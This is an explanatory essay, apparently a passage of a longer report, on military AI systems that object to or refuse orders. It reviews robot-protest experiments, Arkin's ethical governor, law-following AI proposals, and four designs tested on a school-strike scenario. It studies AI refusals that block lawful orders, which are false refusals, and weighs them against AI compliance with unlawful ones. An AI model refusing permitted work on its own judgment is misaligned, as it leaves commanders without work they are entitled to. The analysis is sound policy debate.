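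None of this research tested objections. In the aircraft task the AI identified a target, and in the Israeli study it supplied the case for a strike, whereas an objection is a reason to hold back. A soldier who won't kill civilians on an AI's recommendation might welcome an AI's reason not to, so distrust of AI targeting does not imply distrust of AI objections. The aircraft experiments also could not show whether people become less careful when an AI stays silent, because participants who got no advice had no chance to change their answers. Officers may well dismiss an AI's objections and still take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as some readers of mammograms relied on a computer aid they mistrusted.

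### A robot that asks people to stop

In the closest experiments to an AI objection, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014) had people order a toy-sized humanoid robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. The robot had just built one of the towers and acted proud of it. In one condition, it protested when ordered to destroy that tower. About half of the participants in that condition spared the tower, compared with none when the robot did not protest.

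A follow-up tested whether the robot's voice was responsible. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, used the same task with 42 students at Tufts University. The robot spoke to half of them and showed its words on a laptop to the rest. It first pointed out that it had just built the tower, then pleaded that it had worked hard on it, then sobbed or displayed a crying face. It obeyed the fourth command. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protest spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read it. The paper suggests that speech probably worked slightly better, but more students spared the tower after reading the protest, and the difference could easily be chance.

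Many students backed down even though the robot would have complied after objecting, which shows that an objection can change people's minds without blocking anything. The objection also worked as text on a screen, the form a planning system would probably use.

But the students lost almost nothing by sparing the tower, since they could complete the task by knocking down a different one, and they weren't under fire. The robot appealed to pity, while a military system would appeal to law or facts. The robot also protested about only one tower, in one session. A student who had seen the same robot cry every day for a month might have knocked the tower down without hesitating. The experiments are good evidence that people will listen to a machine's first objection, but they didn't test whether people would still listen after hundreds of them.

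### Who should be able to refuse

The case for machines that can refuse orders starts with cases where people obeyed illegal ones. American soldiers massacred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the killing would have been worse if Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, had not landed to help the villagers and challenged the officer in charge. The article raises the possibility that a drone could one day do what Thompson did. Even some critics of autonomous weapons seem to want machines that can refuse. According to *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Amnesty International objects to such weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order.

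The proposals differ in how much they would have a machine judge, and so in how often it would refuse by mistake. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", one of the more ambitious, checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and suppresses attacks that would break them. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a version in which each rule comes with a short and a detailed explanation in words, so that the system can show the operator which rule an order would break. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a responsibility advisor and discusses letting the operator override the system on condition of accepting responsibility for the override.

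This design handles false refusals fairly well. The operator learns the reason for a refusal, can check it and can proceed anyway, but has a personal motive not to do so lightly. One weakness may be the flag that marks whether each rule is active. The flag is useful because rules of engagement change between missions, but a rule that someone turns off for one mission could stay off for the next, as the Alaskan terrain alerts did.

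Galliott and Scholz propose a weapon that makes far fewer judgements. It would abandon an attack only if it detected a protected object or behaviour, such as a red cross or a sign of surrender, that the people who chose the target had not expected. They argue that Arkin's broader system has to interpret more, and so has more chances to make a fatal error. Limiting refusals to unexpected findings also prevents many false ones. If a legal adviser has already considered that a building used to be a school, the weapon need not refuse for that reason. But it would also fail to refuse many attacks that it should. A weapon that looks for red crosses will carry out an attack that kills fifty civilians for a trivial military gain if no protective symbol is in view.

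Lawyers have proposed thresholds between these two. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard discuss a machine that could refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful, otherwise break the law of war, or seem immoral. The choice of threshold would make a large difference to a commander, because few lawful orders look manifestly unlawful to a system with good information, while most wars involve daily orders that seem immoral to somebody.

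*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with AI that refuses too little. It argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, and that agents not designed this way, which it calls "AI henchmen", might follow unlawful orders more willingly than human officials do. A shorter article for Lawfare bases the argument on punishment. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, and fear of prosecution gives them a reason to do so, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI.

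The proposal includes legal requirements for some uses of AI, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Such a requirement would make it harder for a defence ministry to order a model that never refuses. It would not make the refusals more accurate, and a mandatory device can still be abandoned if it annoys enough people, as the seat-belt interlock was. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives reasons to expect mistakes. Legal rules come in many kinds, their words change meaning with context, and applying them can require knowledge of the whole situation. The AI that objects to a strike on an empty school makes a mistake of this last kind, because it applies the rule without information about the rockets.

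Defence officials who want AI for any lawful use, with officers and lawyers deciding what is lawful, would in effect leave refusal to people. This avoids all false refusals by machines, but it depends on people being willing to refuse. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that soldiers need a legally protected right to refuse orders that break the legal limits on force. The article does not discuss AI, but that right would matter more if machines were built never to refuse orders.

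Much of the disagreement depends on how many people an order still has to pass through. If a planner, a lawyer and a gun crew all handle a strike, each of them can refuse, and an AI's refusal adds little protection and a lot of annoyance. If AI agents do all that work under one officer, an AI's refusal may be the only one possible. The same false-refusal rate could then be worth tolerating.

### Four designs and one strike order

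The AI's design affects both the burden on officers and what happens when the AI is right. Take again the order to strike a building that the map data list as a school, this time from a brigade commander. It is 02:10, and the enemy will probably launch rockets from the building at 02:30. In the lawful version, the pupils have gone and a legal adviser has approved the strike, but the approval never reached the AI. In the unlawful version, families moved into the building yesterday. The AI has processed drone pictures that show them, but nobody at headquarters has looked at the pictures.

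| Design | If the strike is lawful | If families are inside | Most likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | No delay | The strike goes ahead and leaves a record | Nobody reads the log in time |
| Objection | A minute or so to check | The commander may look and stop | Officers dismiss it unread |
| Objection that needs a second officer | About ten minutes' delay | Two people would have to overlook the problem | The second officer signs out of habit |
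| Hard refusal | The staff plan by hand, perhaps too late | The AI gives no help, but the staff still can | The unit or the buyer removes it |

With a silent log, the AI prepares the plan and records its doubts for someone to read later. The log doesn't interrupt anyone in the brigade, so only people with something to hide have much reason to disable it. It can't save the families that night, but it might deter a commander who knows that an outside inspector will read the entries. However, about 200 of the 209 entries in eleven months would be false alarms, and the inspector might lose interest in them just as an officer would.

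An ordinary objection gives the commander a chance to stop in time, especially if it is specific. "This target may be unlawful" provides little more information than a buzzer. "Drone pictures from 01:40 show about thirty people inside" takes seconds to check and differs from yesterday's objection. If the order is lawful, the AI could say that it has no legal approval on file, and the commander could send one. But a commander who has already dismissed twenty objections this month may dismiss this one too.

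Requiring a second officer to agree guards against that. If each review takes ten minutes, 209 objections take about 35 hours over eleven months, which is a modest burden for a headquarters. But on this night the review uses half the time available, and if the second officer is asleep or out of contact, the objection becomes a refusal. The second officer should come from outside the commander's team, because a subordinate may find it hard to say no. Anyone who signs four false objections a week may also stop reading them, as some users of coding agents probably did with permission prompts.

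In a hard refusal the AI produces nothing, and at the assumed rates it would block about 22 lawful orders for every unlawful one. If the staff can plan the strike by hand in fifteen minutes, the refusal is a nuisance in the lawful version and may not save anyone in the unlawful one, unless it prompts somebody to look at the pictures. If they can't plan it without the AI, the refusal protects the families in the unlawful version but lets the rockets be launched in the lawful one, which a brigade would not tolerate 200 times.

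For most orders that could kill civilians or harm prisoners, the best of the four options seems to be an objection that goes to a second officer, together with a log that the unit can't edit. This works even if only 4% of objections are correct, because each one delays the operation by ten minutes rather than stopping it. It also gives some protection against a commander who intends a crime, provided the second officer doesn't report to that commander. For orders with less at stake, an ordinary objection or the log alone could be enough, which would keep the second officer's workload down.

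Hard refusal is easier to defend for a short list of cases like those Galliott and Scholz propose, where the AI is rarely wrong and there is rarely a lawful reason to proceed. At a false-refusal rate of 0.1%, the AI would block about one lawful order for each unlawful one. Many commanders might accept that if the blocked orders could wait.
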